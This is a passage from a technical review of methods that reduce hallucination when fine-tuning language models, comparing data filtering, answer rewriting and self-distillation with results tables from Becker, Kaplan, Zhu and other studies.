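| Never | 55.3 | 45.0 |
| Up to 25% of the time | 58.0 | 52.4 |
| 25–50% | 59.3 | 58.8 |
| 50–75% | 59.1 | 57.7 |
| Over 75% | 54.0 | 55.2 |

Training on eight times as much data lowered the model's score by about 10 points when the facts were unknown to it, and by almost nothing when it knew them fairly well. This makes it harder to separate the part of NOVA's gain that comes from using less data from the part that comes from choosing familiar examples. Any selector that drops 95% of Alpaca also drops most of its unfamiliar facts, so even the benefit of a smaller dataset may come from removing facts the model doesn't know. A developer could get that part of the gain without testing familiarity.

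For long answers, Becker and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled test. They kept the prompts and the number of training answers fixed, and varied only how many of the knowledge-dependent claims in those answers were known to Qwen3-4B. When the trained models wrote biographies, 51.8% of claims were supported if all the training claims were known, 39.5% if half were, and 39.1% if none were. But the model trained only on known claims refused 214 of the 500 requests, while the other two refused 13 and 4, so its biographies probably left out many of the people who were hardest to write about accurately.

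### Discarding, supplying the facts or refusing

Wan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Verification to Nip Hallucination in the Bud*, tested the base model on each example instead of ranking the examples. GPT-3.5 picked out the instructions that need outside knowledge, wrote a background passage for each and turned it into three multiple-choice questions with four options. The base model had to answer all three correctly. A model that guesses passes one test in 64, but a model that gets 80% of such questions right still fails about half of its tests.

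The exam tests the model on what GPT-3.5 wrote about the topic, not on the claims in the training answer. A model could pass without knowing a detail in the answer, or fail because of a detail that isn't in the answer.

Wan and colleagues tried three treatments for the failed examples. They put the background passage into the instruction, discarded the example, or replaced its answer with a sentence saying that the model lacks the information. They trained four base models on 70,000 examples and used GPT-4 to check the models' answers for false statements. The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one false statement, excluding refusals and averaged over four sets of test prompts.

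| Base model | Ordinary SFT | Background supplied | Discarded | Trained to refuse | Test prompts refused after refusal training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 7B | 65.7 | 68.1 | 62.0 | 54.4 | 62.8 |
| Llama-2 7B | 42.4 | 39.4 | 38.1 | 37.0 | 18.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 41.0 | 38.9 | 39.0 | 36.4 | 8.2 |
| Llama-2 13B | 35.4 | 32.8 | 33.7 | 30.1 | 20.6 |

Discarding lowered the rate for every model, but only by 1.6 to 4.4 points. GPT-4's helpfulness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, hardly changed. Supplying the background worked about as well for three of the four models and kept every example, so a smaller dataset can't be the only reason these methods help. It failed for Pythia, which knew the least, with about 30% of its examples failing the exam. Wan and colleagues suggest that Pythia came to depend on background passages that were missing from the test prompts.

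Refusal training has the lowest rates, partly because refused prompts are excluded from the average. Models trained with ordinary SFT made false statements much more often on those prompts than on the rest, so the refusal-trained models were mostly refusing risky questions. Helpfulness dropped by 0.4 points for Mistral and 2.7 for Pythia, with the two Llama models in between.

### What a long answer loses

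Discarding whole examples suits short answers, which may contain only one fact. With a long answer, one unfamiliar detail can lead to discarding everything else the answer would have taught the model. Recall Rewrite deleted one sentence from the answer about dark matter, but a strict rule of discarding any example with an unknown claim would have thrown away the seven known claims too.

In Becker and colleagues' data for Qwen3-4B, a developer who kept only the 1,127 answers with no unknown claims would lose 67% of the examples to get rid of 13% of the claims. The discarded answers would have about 3.5 unknown claims each, and most of their other claims would be safe to keep. The remaining answers would also tend to be short, since a longer answer is more likely to include an unknown claim.

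NOVA has no such rule, but its matching test can have much the same effect. Two answers match only if each follows from the other, so a dataset answer with one extra fact fails to match an otherwise identical answer from the model. This happens even if the model knows the fact but left it out. When an answer contains dozens of claims, a match is very unlikely, and the familiarity score falls to zero or close to it.

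The examples at the bottom of NOVA's rankings suggest that it penalises open-ended requests as well as unfamiliar facts. The least familiar example is a request for five songs for a summer party, which has countless good answers. When the familiarity and quality ranks are averaged, the lowest example is a question about how to impress a customer, answered with advice to listen carefully and keep promises. Llama-3-8B surely knows this advice, but ten of its answers to the question will rarely match. NOVA could set such requests aside first, as FLAME and UNIT_cut do.

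A developer can also keep the whole answer but exclude the doubtful facts from the training objective, as Altinisik and colleagues did with false intermediate answers. Xu and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B, using labels for how well supported each sentence was instead of testing the model's knowledge. The resulting model scored 73.8 on their factual tests, about the same as ordinary SFT at 74.0.

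## Self-distillation that keeps the facts of the human answer

Cutting claims and dropping examples remove correct information, so neither suits a developer who wants the model to learn it, such as a company adding facts about its own products. Self-distillation keeps the facts and changes how the model learns them. One copy of the model, the teacher, supplies text or next-word probabilities, and another copy, the student, trains on this output.

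### Rewriting the answer in the model's own words

Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, wanted to teach a chat model new tasks without weakening its other abilities. In their method, Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning, the model is given an instruction and the dataset's answer, writes its own response using that answer as a guide, and then trains on that response. For math problems, a program compares the final results of the two answers and keeps the dataset's answer if they differ.

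The rewritten answers are closer to what the model would have written, so training on them changes it less. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2 7B on the original Alpaca answers, its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 66.0% to 27.6%. With rewritten answers, it fell only to 65.1%. Training on function calls cut the model's score on school mathematics from 29.4% to 21.5%, while training on the rewritten version left it at 29.1%.

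None of these results measures hallucination. The closest tests are multiple-choice benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects). Scores on these barely changed after either kind of training, so rewriting had almost no loss to prevent. Multiple-choice questions also can't show what a model invents in a long answer.

A rewritten answer can match the model's style and still contain a fact the model never learned. Given the human answer about dark matter as a guide, Qwen3-4B would probably repeat the 85% figure it had failed to recall. In Lin and colleagues' pilot study, which comes close to testing this, training on biographies written from Wikipedia passages gave no better accuracy than training on biographies written from memory.

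Measures of how familiar a text is to a model can miss this problem. In *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Ren, Chen and Liu (2025) looked for training answers that match a model's own style. They found that perplexity, a standard measure of how improbable a text is under a model, is often low for repetitive or step-by-step answers, whether or not those answers are good to train on. Their improved measure puts one of the model's own answers in the prompt as a style example. The measure works almost as well when that example is wrong, which suggests that it depends much more on style than on facts.

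A developer could add a fact-check, as *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) does before training on candidate answers. Its prompt says to be strict about clear errors but to lean toward accepting an answer when in doubt. Such a check is meant to catch false claims, and a fact in a human answer that is unfamiliar to the model is usually true, so it would probably pass.

### Learning from a copy that has seen the answer

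In ordinary SFT, the next word of the demonstration counts as the only correct choice at each position, so training pushes its probability toward 1 and the probability of every other word toward 0, including good synonyms. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, propose a softer target called Gold-Conditioned Distillation (GCD).

1. The teacher's prompt contains the instruction, the full correct answer and a request to repeat it. The student's prompt contains only the instruction.
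2. Both copies read through the correct answer, and at each position they give probabilities for the next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.
4. After each update, the teacher's weights move 1% of the way toward the student's.

For an instruction x and a correct answer y of T tokens, the loss is

L = (1/T) Σₜ KL( p_teacher(· | x, y, y₍<ₜ₎) ‖ p_student(· | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ),

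where y₍<ₜ₎ is the part of the answer before position t. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)],

with the sum taken over every token w in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two sets are identical.

Zhu and colleagues looked at the positions in a tool-use dataset where the teacher's next-token predictions were least certain. The teacher gave the correct token an average probability of 0.55 and gave much of the remaining probability to alternatives such as "mass" for "weight". Ordinary SFT raised the model's own probability for the correct token from 0.10 to 0.94, while GCD raised it to 0.86.

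This allows other wordings, but the student can still learn to produce unfamiliar facts, because the teacher can copy an unfamiliar name or date from the answer in its prompt. Zhu and colleagues count this as a benefit. They trained three models on paraphrases of 400 questions about news from after the models' pre-training, then tested them on the original questions. Before training, no model got more than 1.5% right.

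| Model | News questions right, SFT (%) | News questions right, GCD (%) | TruthfulQA before (%) | TruthfulQA, SFT (%) | TruthfulQA, GCD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.8 | 38.0 | 58.6 | 36.8 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.5 | 38.8 | 53.5 | 36.5 | 36.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 | 45.8 | 54.5 | 38.5 | 40.2 |

GCD taught the news about as well as ordinary SFT did. But scores on TruthfulQA, the study's only test of truthfulness, fell by 14 to 22 points with both methods. MMLU scores fell by less than 5 points, so a loss of general knowledge alone doesn't explain the drop. After SFT on the tool-use data, which has ten times as many examples and far fewer new facts about the world, TruthfulQA scores fell by less than 7 points. The new facts may have caused the larger drop, but the news answers are also much shorter than the tool-use answers, and a change of format could affect the score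 too. TruthfulQA also tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, not whether it invents details about obscure subjects.

GCD is a variation on a method from *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026). That method is also called Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning, but it differs from Yang and colleagues' method of the same name. The student writes its own answer, and a teacher that has seen the correct one gives probabilities at each position of the student's text, so the student trains on the mistakes it actually makes. The method takes about four times as long as ordinary SFT, and the student sometimes picks up phrases such as "Based on the text" although it has been given no text.

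Shenfeld and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B about natural disasters from 2025. With their method, 89% of its answers had every detail right, compared with 80% after ordinary SFT. Under a looser standard, which requires some correct information and no false statements, the figures were 100% and 95%. On questions that depended on the new facts only indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid, their method scored 98% and SFT scored 80%. The experiment measures false statements, but only about subjects covered in training.

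When Zhu and colleagues tried this method on their news questions, their models answered only 6% to 10% correctly. They suggest that a student with no knowledge of a subject writes mostly wrong answers, and that even a good teacher can give little useful guidance on them. The studies also differed in scale, with Shenfeld and colleagues using about a million tokens of questions and answers and Zhu and colleagues using 400 examples. Shenfeld and colleagues found that their own method did worse than ordinary SFT on a model with three billion parameters.

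A teacher that has seen the answer may also make the student sound overconfident. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that the more information the teacher's prompt contains, the shorter the student's answers become and the less often they express uncertainty. These changes accompanied higher accuracy on science questions and coding but lower accuracy in mathematics. If the same happens with factual questions, the student could stop expressing uncertainty because it was trained to match a teacher that had been given the answer.

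### Holding the model close to an earlier copy

Kaplan and colleagues keep the original prompt and answer and train on the answer as usual, but add a penalty for moving too far from an earlier copy of the model. They want to protect what the model already knows, so they count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model previously answered correctly.

Most of their experiments use short questions made from Wikipedia data, such as which country a place is in or what language a book is in. They sorted the facts with Gekhman and colleagues' test and trained only on those the model always or never got right. The training set had 8,000 facts of each kind, and they held out other known facts for testing.

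The model first makes one pass through the known facts, which teaches it the question format. A frozen copy from this point becomes the teacher, and the student continues training on known and unknown facts together with the loss

L = L_task + λ L_distill.

L_task is the ordinary SFT loss, and L_distill is the average over all token positions of

τ² KL( p_teacher ‖ p_student ).

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. A temperature τ below 1 sharpens both sets of probabilities, and a temperature above 1 flattens them. Kaplan and colleagues use λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

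It may seem odd that a student can learn new facts while staying close to a teacher that doesn't know them. The algebra is simplest with τ = 1. If the teacher gives the training answer a probability p, the loss is lowest when the student gives it

(1 + λp) / (1 + λ)

and multiplies the probability of every other answer by λ / (1 + λ). Suppose the question is which country an unfamiliar town is in, and the answer is Greece. The teacher gives Italy 50%, Spain 30%, Greece 10% and all other countries 10%. With λ = 1, the student's best position is Greece 55%, Italy 25%, Spain 15% and the others 5%. Greece is now its top answer, so it has learned the fact, but the alternatives keep their relative sizes. Ordinary SFT would keep pushing Greece toward 100%.

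When the teacher was a copy of the model from before any fine-tuning, the student learned new facts much more slowly and kept fewer old ones, perhaps because the penalty made it harder for the student to learn the question format. Zhu and colleagues also found that a strong penalty for moving away from the original model hindered learning the news.

### How many known facts survive

With ordinary SFT, accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at about 93% in the first one or two passes, when the model had learned the format but few of the unknown facts. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned those facts. With self-distillation, accuracy fell by about 2 points. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-1.5B at the end of training.

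| Training | Unknown facts learned (%) | Held-out known facts right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Known facts only | – | 95.8 |
| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1 | 78.2 |

Self-distillation barely reduced how many new facts the model learned. Kaplan and colleagues also tried four methods that limit changes to the model's weights rather than to its output, and none kept more than 83.4% of the held-out facts while still learning the new ones. With two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was about 85% after ordinary SFT and about 95% after self-distillation.

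Accuracy fell more on facts that the small model knew less securely, getting them right with some prompts but not others. Ordinary SFT lowered accuracy on these facts from about 64% to 43%, while self-distillation lowered it to about 58%.

Training on known facts alone kept the most held-out facts, so a developer who has no use for the new facts loses nothing on this measure by removing them. Unexpectedly, it also caused the largest drop in accuracy on weakly stored facts, for which the right answer was never the model's first choice in the initial test but sometimes appeared in random samples. Accuracy on these was about 15% to 17% before training, 14% after ordinary SFT, 13% after self-distillation, and only 4% or 5% after training on known facts alone. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practising only on easy facts makes the harder ones less accessible. Ye and colleagues similarly found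 that training on the best-known facts did slightly worse than training on moderately known ones. A filter that keeps only what the model knows perfectly may therefore be too strict. Recall Rewrite can accept a claim after two good answers in ten, so it should be less prone to this problem than a method that keeps only the most familiar few percent.

A developer can also limit learning to part of the network. Attention layers move information between the words of a text, while feed-forward layers process each position separately and seem to store many facts. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers, the model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and it kept nearly all the old ones. This method doesn't require testing what the model knows or any rewriting. However, when discussing other models, the paper says that updating the whole attention block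 does not prevent forgetting, while updating just one part of it does. The paper's table of results contradicts this, so anyone who uses the method should check it on their own model.

### A test on ordinary instructions

Short questions about countries and languages are much cleaner than real training data, so Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for five passes on 15,000 Alpaca examples. They had another model pick out the facts in the data and turn them into questions, then measured accuracy on 229 held-out questions that the base model could answer reliably. The last column gives the AlpacaEval score after the fourth pass; it was 38.8% before training.

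| Training | Accuracy before (%) | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 82.1 | 82.1 | 84.3 | 86.9 | 80.3 | 79.5 | 50.5 |
| Self-distillation | 82.1 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 84.7 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 52.3 |
| Attention layers only | 81.7 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 84.7 | 86.0 | 47.2 |

Kaplan and colleagues measure every loss from 86.9%, the highest figure in the table, which gives drops of 7.4 points for ordinary SFT, 1.7 for self-distillation and 0.9 for training attention layers only. But that figure is ordinary SFT's own peak. Measured from each method's starting point, ordinary SFT lost 2.6 points, while the other two gained 3 or 4. The final gap between ordinary SFT and self-distillation is 13 questions out of 229.

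Self-distillation makes it less important to choose the right time to stop training. Ordinary SFT produced the most accurate model in the table after three passes, but a developer would have had difficulty knowing to stop there, because the AlpacaEval scores were better after the fourth pass, when accuracy had already dropped.

The AlpacaEval scores come from only 200 instructions, so each has a standard error of about 3.5 points. All three methods clearly improved on the base model, but the differences between them could be due to chance.

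### Teaching the model about invented places

To find out why new facts damage old ones, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some names recombined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions and training procedure were the same for both kinds of name, and the model learned every new fact.

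Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with a million city-like names, but by only about 4 with a million codes. The researchers then made intermediate names by replacing one or two parts of a city-like name with pieces of a code, and taught the model 10,000 facts about each kind of name. They also measured how similar the base model's internal representations of these names were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means the representations point in the same direction.

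| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| City-like, two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| City-like, one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with old facts about similar things. A shortage of space can't explain the results, because a million codes should take up at least as much room as 10,000 names. They also argue against the explanation that the model learned to answer regardless of knowledge. It practised answering unknown questions just as often with codes as with names, so such a habit should have done similar harm in both cases.

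The self-distillation results fit this conclusion. The internal representations of real places drifted about twice as far during ordinary SFT on city-like names as during training on codes, but with self-distillation they drifted no further than with codes. The self-distillation penalty worked nearly as well when the researchers applied it only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position, and it had no effect when they used 76 random tokens. It seems to work by protecting the plausible alternatives, such as the names of other countries.

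Kaplan and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of the interference. Each place x has a vector kₓ, each answer y has a vector u_y, and a matrix W stores the facts. The score of answer y for place x is u_yᵀ W kₓ. One training step on a new place n with answer a adds η(u_a − ū)kₙᵀ to W, where η is the learning rate and ū is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. For an old place h, the score of answer y therefore changes by

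η · [u_y · (u_a − ū)] · [kₙ · k_h].

The last factor is how similar the model's representations of the two places are. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan toward Greece, and the push is stronger when the representations are more alike. Over M new facts, the risk of forgetting grows with S, which is M times the average squared similarity. An old fact is safer if the model initially preferred the right answer by a wide margin, which agrees with the heavier losses among insecure facts.

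The model correctly predicts the order of the four rows in the table, but it accounts poorly for the number of facts. Using the similarities above, a million codes give an S of at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000. Ten thousand city-like names can't give more than 10,000, even if every one were identical to a real city. The model therefore predicts more damage from the codes, but they caused a drop of about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. Perhaps all the representations share a large common component that raises their measured similarity without causing interference. Kaplan and colleagues describe the model as qualitative.

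### Lost facts and invented ones

The experiment with invented places is good evidence about whether the model forgets facts, but much weaker evidence about whether it makes them up. Every test question concerned a real place whose country the model had known. A habit of answering without knowledge would show up mainly on questions the model can't answer, and the test had none. The model could also have learned to guess a country only for names that look like random codes, which would not change its answers about Milan.

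In Becker and colleagues' experiment with different shares of known claims, all three models trained on the same 302 refusals. On the 500 WildHalu prompts, as on biographies, the model whose training answers contained only known claims refused most often. It refused 97 times, compared with 45 times when half the knowledge-dependent claims were known and 22 times when none were. A learned habit explains this difference more readily than damage to stored facts. If the training answers contain only known claims, the model can learn to answer when it has the knowledge and to refuse when it doesn't. If they are full of unknown claims, a lack of knowledge is no longer a cue to refuse. The evidence comes from a single base model, and the answers with more known claims were also somewhat longer, which may have had some effect.

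The timing also differs. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, models began to lose known facts after the first one or two passes on short questions and after the third on Alpaca. In Wu and colleagues' tests, long answers were already less truthful after three passes. The two kinds of damage may overlap, but long answers seem to become less truthful before much forgetting has occurred.

If interference were the only problem, a filter would not need to remove every unknown fact. It could concentrate on new facts about familiar-looking people and places, since an unknown fact about something unlike anything the model has learned would be nearly harmless. But if fine-tuning also teaches the model a habit of asserting things it has no basis for, an isolated unknown fact can still do harm. Self-distillation leaves the unsupported assertion in the demonstration. In the example of the unfamiliar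 town, the student still learns to answer "Greece", just with less confidence.

Becker and colleagues describe the two approaches as orthogonal, meaning they work by separate mechanisms. In principle, a developer could combine them by cutting the unknown claims that serve no purpose, keeping the ones the model needs to learn, and training on the result with Kaplan and colleagues' penalty. A test of whether this reduces both kinds of error would have to include questions the base model could answer and requests about people who rarely appear in its training data.

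## Gains and costs when the methods are run on the same data

Researchers have tested most of these methods with different base models, datasets and scoring methods, so nobody can compare the published gains directly. Becker and colleagues ran four of the methods under the same conditions. They fine-tuned five copies of Qwen3-4B, a base model with four billion parameters, on the same 3,468 English instructions from Open Assistant, using a different set of answers for each copy. One copy trained on the human answers, as in ordinary SFT, and each of the other four trained on answers from one method. FLAME and Evidence Rewrite start from the model's own writing, while UNIT_cut and Recall Rewrite cut unknown claims from the human answers. All five copies trained with the same settings for five passes through their data, or about 540 steps.

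Each model then wrote answers about 500 WildHalu names and 500 people. GPT-4 split the answers into claims, and GPT-4o mini checked the WildHalu claims against Google Search results and the biography claims against the person's Wikipedia page.

### Results for the five models

FActScore here counts a refusal as fully supported. The other claim figures cover only the prompts a model answered. The numbers of unsupported claims are estimates based on the two columns before them.

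| WildHalu, 500 prompts | FActScore | Supported claims | Share supported (%) | Unsupported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 74.4 | 8,059 | 76.6 | 2,500 | 2 |
| FLAME | 74.4 | 7,882 | 73.0 | 2,900 | 6 |
| UNIT_cut | 79.4 | 8,111 | 81.2 | 1,900 | 0 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 78.3 | 7,842 | 80.1 | 1,900 | 1 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.1 | 6,157 | 84.2 | 1,200 | 55 |

| Biographies, 500 prompts | FActScore | Supported claims | Share supported (%) | Unsupported claims | Refusals |
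|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 34.1 | 5,061 | 36.0 | 9,000 | 4 |
| FLAME | 33.4 | 5,066 | 34.0 | 9,800 | 6 |
| UNIT_cut | 43.1 | 5,043 | 45.1 | 6,100 | 3 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 39.9 | 3,663 | 42.3 | 5,000 | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 76.4 | 2,561 | 56.2 | 2,000 | 252 |

FLAME gained nothing over ordinary SFT and made more unsupported claims on both the WildHalu and biography prompts. UNIT_cut gained 5 points on WildHalu and 9 on biographies. The number of supported claims hardly changed, while unsupported claims fell by about a quarter on WildHalu and a third on biographies. Evidence Rewrite gained slightly less, and its biographies lost more than a quarter of their supported claims.

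Recall Rewrite has by far the highest scores, but it also has the fewest supported claims and refused about half of the biography requests.

Becker and colleagues tested whether other methods' scores differed significantly from Recall Rewrite's, and found clear differences for ordinary SFT, FLAME and UNIT_cut. They didn't test the differences among those other methods, and their tests can't measure how much a method's scores would change if it were trained again.

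Training on a larger dataset did not solve the hallucination problem. The same base model, trained by ordinary SFT on the much larger Tülu 3 dataset, scored 77.2 on WildHalu and 33.3 on biographies.

### Why FLAME may have gained nothing

Becker and colleagues conclude that a model's own answers don't reliably show what it knows. They don't investigate why the gain that Lin and colleagues reported did not appear, so the explanations here are conjecture.

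The most obvious difference is the base model. Lin and colleagues used one with 70 billion parameters, and a model with four billion probably writes more errors into its own training answers. Results for Evidence Rewrite give this explanation some support. Becker and colleagues tested a version without the lengthening step, which differed from FLAME mainly by the fact-check and the rewriting. It scored 2.4 points higher than FLAME on WildHalu and 3.3 points higher on biographies. However, GPT-4o mini also rewrote those answers, so the change of style could be responsible.

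The two studies also differed in how often the model saw each answer. Lin and colleagues sampled ten answers to each fact-seeking instruction and trained briefly enough that the model saw each answer about once. Becker and colleagues used one answer per instruction and trained on it five times. Five repetitions might teach the model to state an invented date that may do little harm when it appears once among ten varied answers.

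There may also have been less damage to undo, but Becker and colleagues give no score for the prompted base model, so the size of that damage is unknown. The independent retraining in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* used the original 70B model and still gained only 0.7 points on biographies, so model size can't be the whole explanation.

In that retraining, FLAME's SFT model was less useful than the ordinary SFT model. Against a common opponent, it won 19.3% of comparisons, while the ordinary model won 26.1%. In the original study, FLAME's SFT model did slightly better (29.1% against 27.1%). The new FLAME training set lacked the 1,630 grading examples that Lin and colleagues had included, which may have contributed to the drop.

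### Taking the biography gain apart

Recall Rewrite raised the biography score by 42.3 points, but most of the gain comes from its 252 refusals. Leaving out the refusals makes the comparison fairer, but it is still uneven because Recall Rewrite's model mostly declined to write about obscure people, while the ordinary model wrote about nearly everyone. The fairest comparison uses only the people both models wrote about.

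| Measure | Ordinary SFT | Recall Rewrite | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies: FActScore, refusals fully supported | 34.1 | 76.4 | 42.3 |
| Biographies: share of claims supported, refusals left out | 36.0 | 56.2 | 20.2 |
| Biographies: the same share, for people both models wrote about | 48.5 | 56.3 | about 8 |
| WildHalu: FActScore, refusals fully supported | 74.4 | 84.1 | 9.7 |
| WildHalu: share of claims supported, refusals left out | 76.6 | 84.2 | 7.6 |
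| WildHalu: the same share, for names both models wrote about | 79.2 | 84.1 | about 5 |

Both models wrote biographies of the same 248 people. The ordinary model's biographies averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims, and Recall Rewrite's averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false. The table's gain of about 8 points comes from these figures and is less than a fifth of the headline gain.

Even this gain could come partly from writing less. Randomly deleting claims from the ordinary model's biographies until they were as short as Recall Rewrite's would leave about 8.9 true and 9.4 false claims. Recall Rewrite's biographies had about 1.4 more true claims and 1.4 fewer false ones. The benefit of better-chosen claims could be smaller still, because a model that stops early may also avoid the doubtful details that tend to come late in an answer.

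UNIT_cut gained about 9 points in the share of supported claims while writing about nearly all 500 people. The comparison is rough because UNIT_cut's figures for the 248 easier people aren't available, but Recall Rewrite shows no clear advantage in the accuracy of the biographies it writes. It differs from UNIT_cut mainly in how often it declines to write one.

Those refusals were mostly well chosen. The ordinary model answered 248 of the 252 refused requests, and in 224 of those answers fewer than 40% of the claims were true. Judging by the totals, its biographies of these people averaged roughly 6 true and 21 false claims. By not writing them, Recall Rewrite avoided about 5,100 false claims and gave up about 1,400 true ones. The avoided false claims make up nearly three quarters of its total reduction in false claims on biographies. Many users would welcome that trade, but refusing to write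 a biography is different from writing a more accurate one.

### How the refusals in the training data affect the score

The refusing behaviour depends heavily on the 302 refusals that GPT-5 mini wrote into Recall Rewrite's training data. Becker and colleagues also trained a model with only 100 of these refusals and the same 3,165 other answers.

| Recall Rewrite's training data | Biography FActScore | Share supported (%) | Supported claims | Biographies refused | WildHalu FActScore | WildHalu prompts refused |
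|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 302 refusals | 76.4 | 56.2 | 2,561 | 252 | 84.1 | 55 |
| 100 refusals | 49.7 | 43.9 | 2,989 | 66 | 82.1 | 32 |

Trained on fewer refusals, the model wrote 186 more biographies, and its score fell by 26.7 points. The extra biographies added 428 supported claims and roughly 1,800 unsupported ones. On WildHalu, where the subjects are less obscure, the score fell by only 2 points.

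The second model is also a better match for UNIT_cut, which hardly ever refuses. On biographies, 43.9% of the second model's claims were supported, slightly below UNIT_cut's 45.1%, even though the second model still declined 66 requests. On WildHalu, its share was slightly higher (82.8% against 81.2%). It made about 2,000 fewer supported claims than UNIT_cut on each dataset.

A large part of Recall Rewrite's biography score depends on how many refusals the rewriter happened to produce. Some of these refusals were mistakes, such as refusing to write a working program or tell a joke. Correcting them would leave the model with fewer refusals to imitate.

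### Varying only the share of known claims

The methods differ in many ways besides how familiar their facts are to the model. Becker and colleagues isolated this factor by comparing three training sets with different shares of known claims. The sets used the same prompts and training settings, and each had 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. All three kept claims that rest on opinion, context or general reasoning.

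| Known claims in training (%) | Claims per training answer | WildHalu FActScore | Share supported (%) | Supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.5 | 86.1 | 84.7 | 5,418 | 97 |
| 50 | 13.8 | 80.4 | 78.7 | 5,806 | 45 |
| 0 | 12.6 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 4,458 | 22 |

| Known claims in training (%) | Biography FActScore | Share supported (%) | Supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
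| 100 | 69.9 | 51.8 | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50 | 38.7 | 39.5 | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0 | 38.4 | 39.1 | 3,680 | 4 |

This is the study's best evidence that unknown claims affect hallucination, although the answers differed somewhat in length because there were fewer unknown claims to keep.

The biography score fell by 31.2 points when the share of known claims dropped from 100% to 50%, but by only another 0.3 when it dropped to 0%, so the effect isn't proportional to the share of unknown claims. Ordinary SFT fits this pattern. About 79% of the knowledge-dependent claims in its training data were known, yet its biographies were slightly less accurate than those of the model trained on no known claims (36.0% supported against 39.1%). The two aren't directly comparable, because the ordinary model wrote longer biographies and had no added refusals in its training data. Still, if accuracy fell steadily as unknown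 claims were added, ordinary SFT should have done much better. Perhaps a modest share of unknown claims is enough to teach the model to answer regardless of what it knows. The experiment had no sets between 50% and 100% known, where such a threshold would show up.

The refusals in the training data carried over to new biographies only when the other answers stayed within the model's knowledge.

An experiment by Kang and colleagues in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) suggests why. They fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions with the options A to D. In one training set, the correct answers to both familiar and unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In the other, the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even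 spread over all four letters, while the second model's approached an even split between B and C. Similarly, a model whose unfamiliar training examples are mostly refusals should tend to refuse when a question is unfamiliar.

The test also roughly checks whether UNIT_cut's gain comes only from writing shorter biographies. The model trained on half-known claims wrote biographies of about 22 claims, the same length as UNIT_cut's, but 39.5% of its claims were supported, compared with 45.1% of UNIT_cut's. Brevity therefore probably explains some but not all of UNIT_cut's gain over ordinary SFT, whose biographies averaged 28 claims. The training sets differed in other ways, including the model that rewrote the answers, so a proper control with claims removed at random is still needed.

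### True claims lost and good answers refused

On WildHalu, Recall Rewrite made about 1,900 fewer supported claims and about 1,300 fewer unsupported claims than ordinary SFT. Most of the drop in supported claims came from shorter answers. For the 444 names that both models wrote about, the average answer had 17.1 supported and 4.5 unsupported claims with ordinary SFT, and 13.8 and 2.6 with Recall Rewrite. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse an unsupported claim is than a missing supported one.

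The refusals on WildHalu were also less well chosen than those on biographies. Of the 55 refused prompts, ordinary SFT had given mostly false answers to 31, but for 8 others, at least 70% of its claims were true. One of these 8 was about Lovenox, a drug that prevents blood clots. Recall Rewrite's model answered that it had insufficient information, although all 21 claims in the ordinary SFT model's answer were supported. Across all 55 prompts, ordinary SFT had given about as many true claims as false ones.

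When both models answered, Recall Rewrite made fewer false claims than ordinary SFT on 265 of the 444 WildHalu prompts and more on 78. On biographies, it made fewer on 215 of 248 and more on 22. Ordinary SFT gave the wrong building material for the Brandenburg Gate and linked the monument to the Peace of Westphalia. Recall Rewrite's answer omitted these details, and all 11 of its claims were supported. Ordinary SFT described Monocle3 as a brain implant for Parkinson's disease, while Recall Rewrite correctly described it as software for analysing gene activity in single cells. The base model must have learned something about Monocle3 in pre-training, since Recall Rewrite's training answers are unlikely to have mentioned it.

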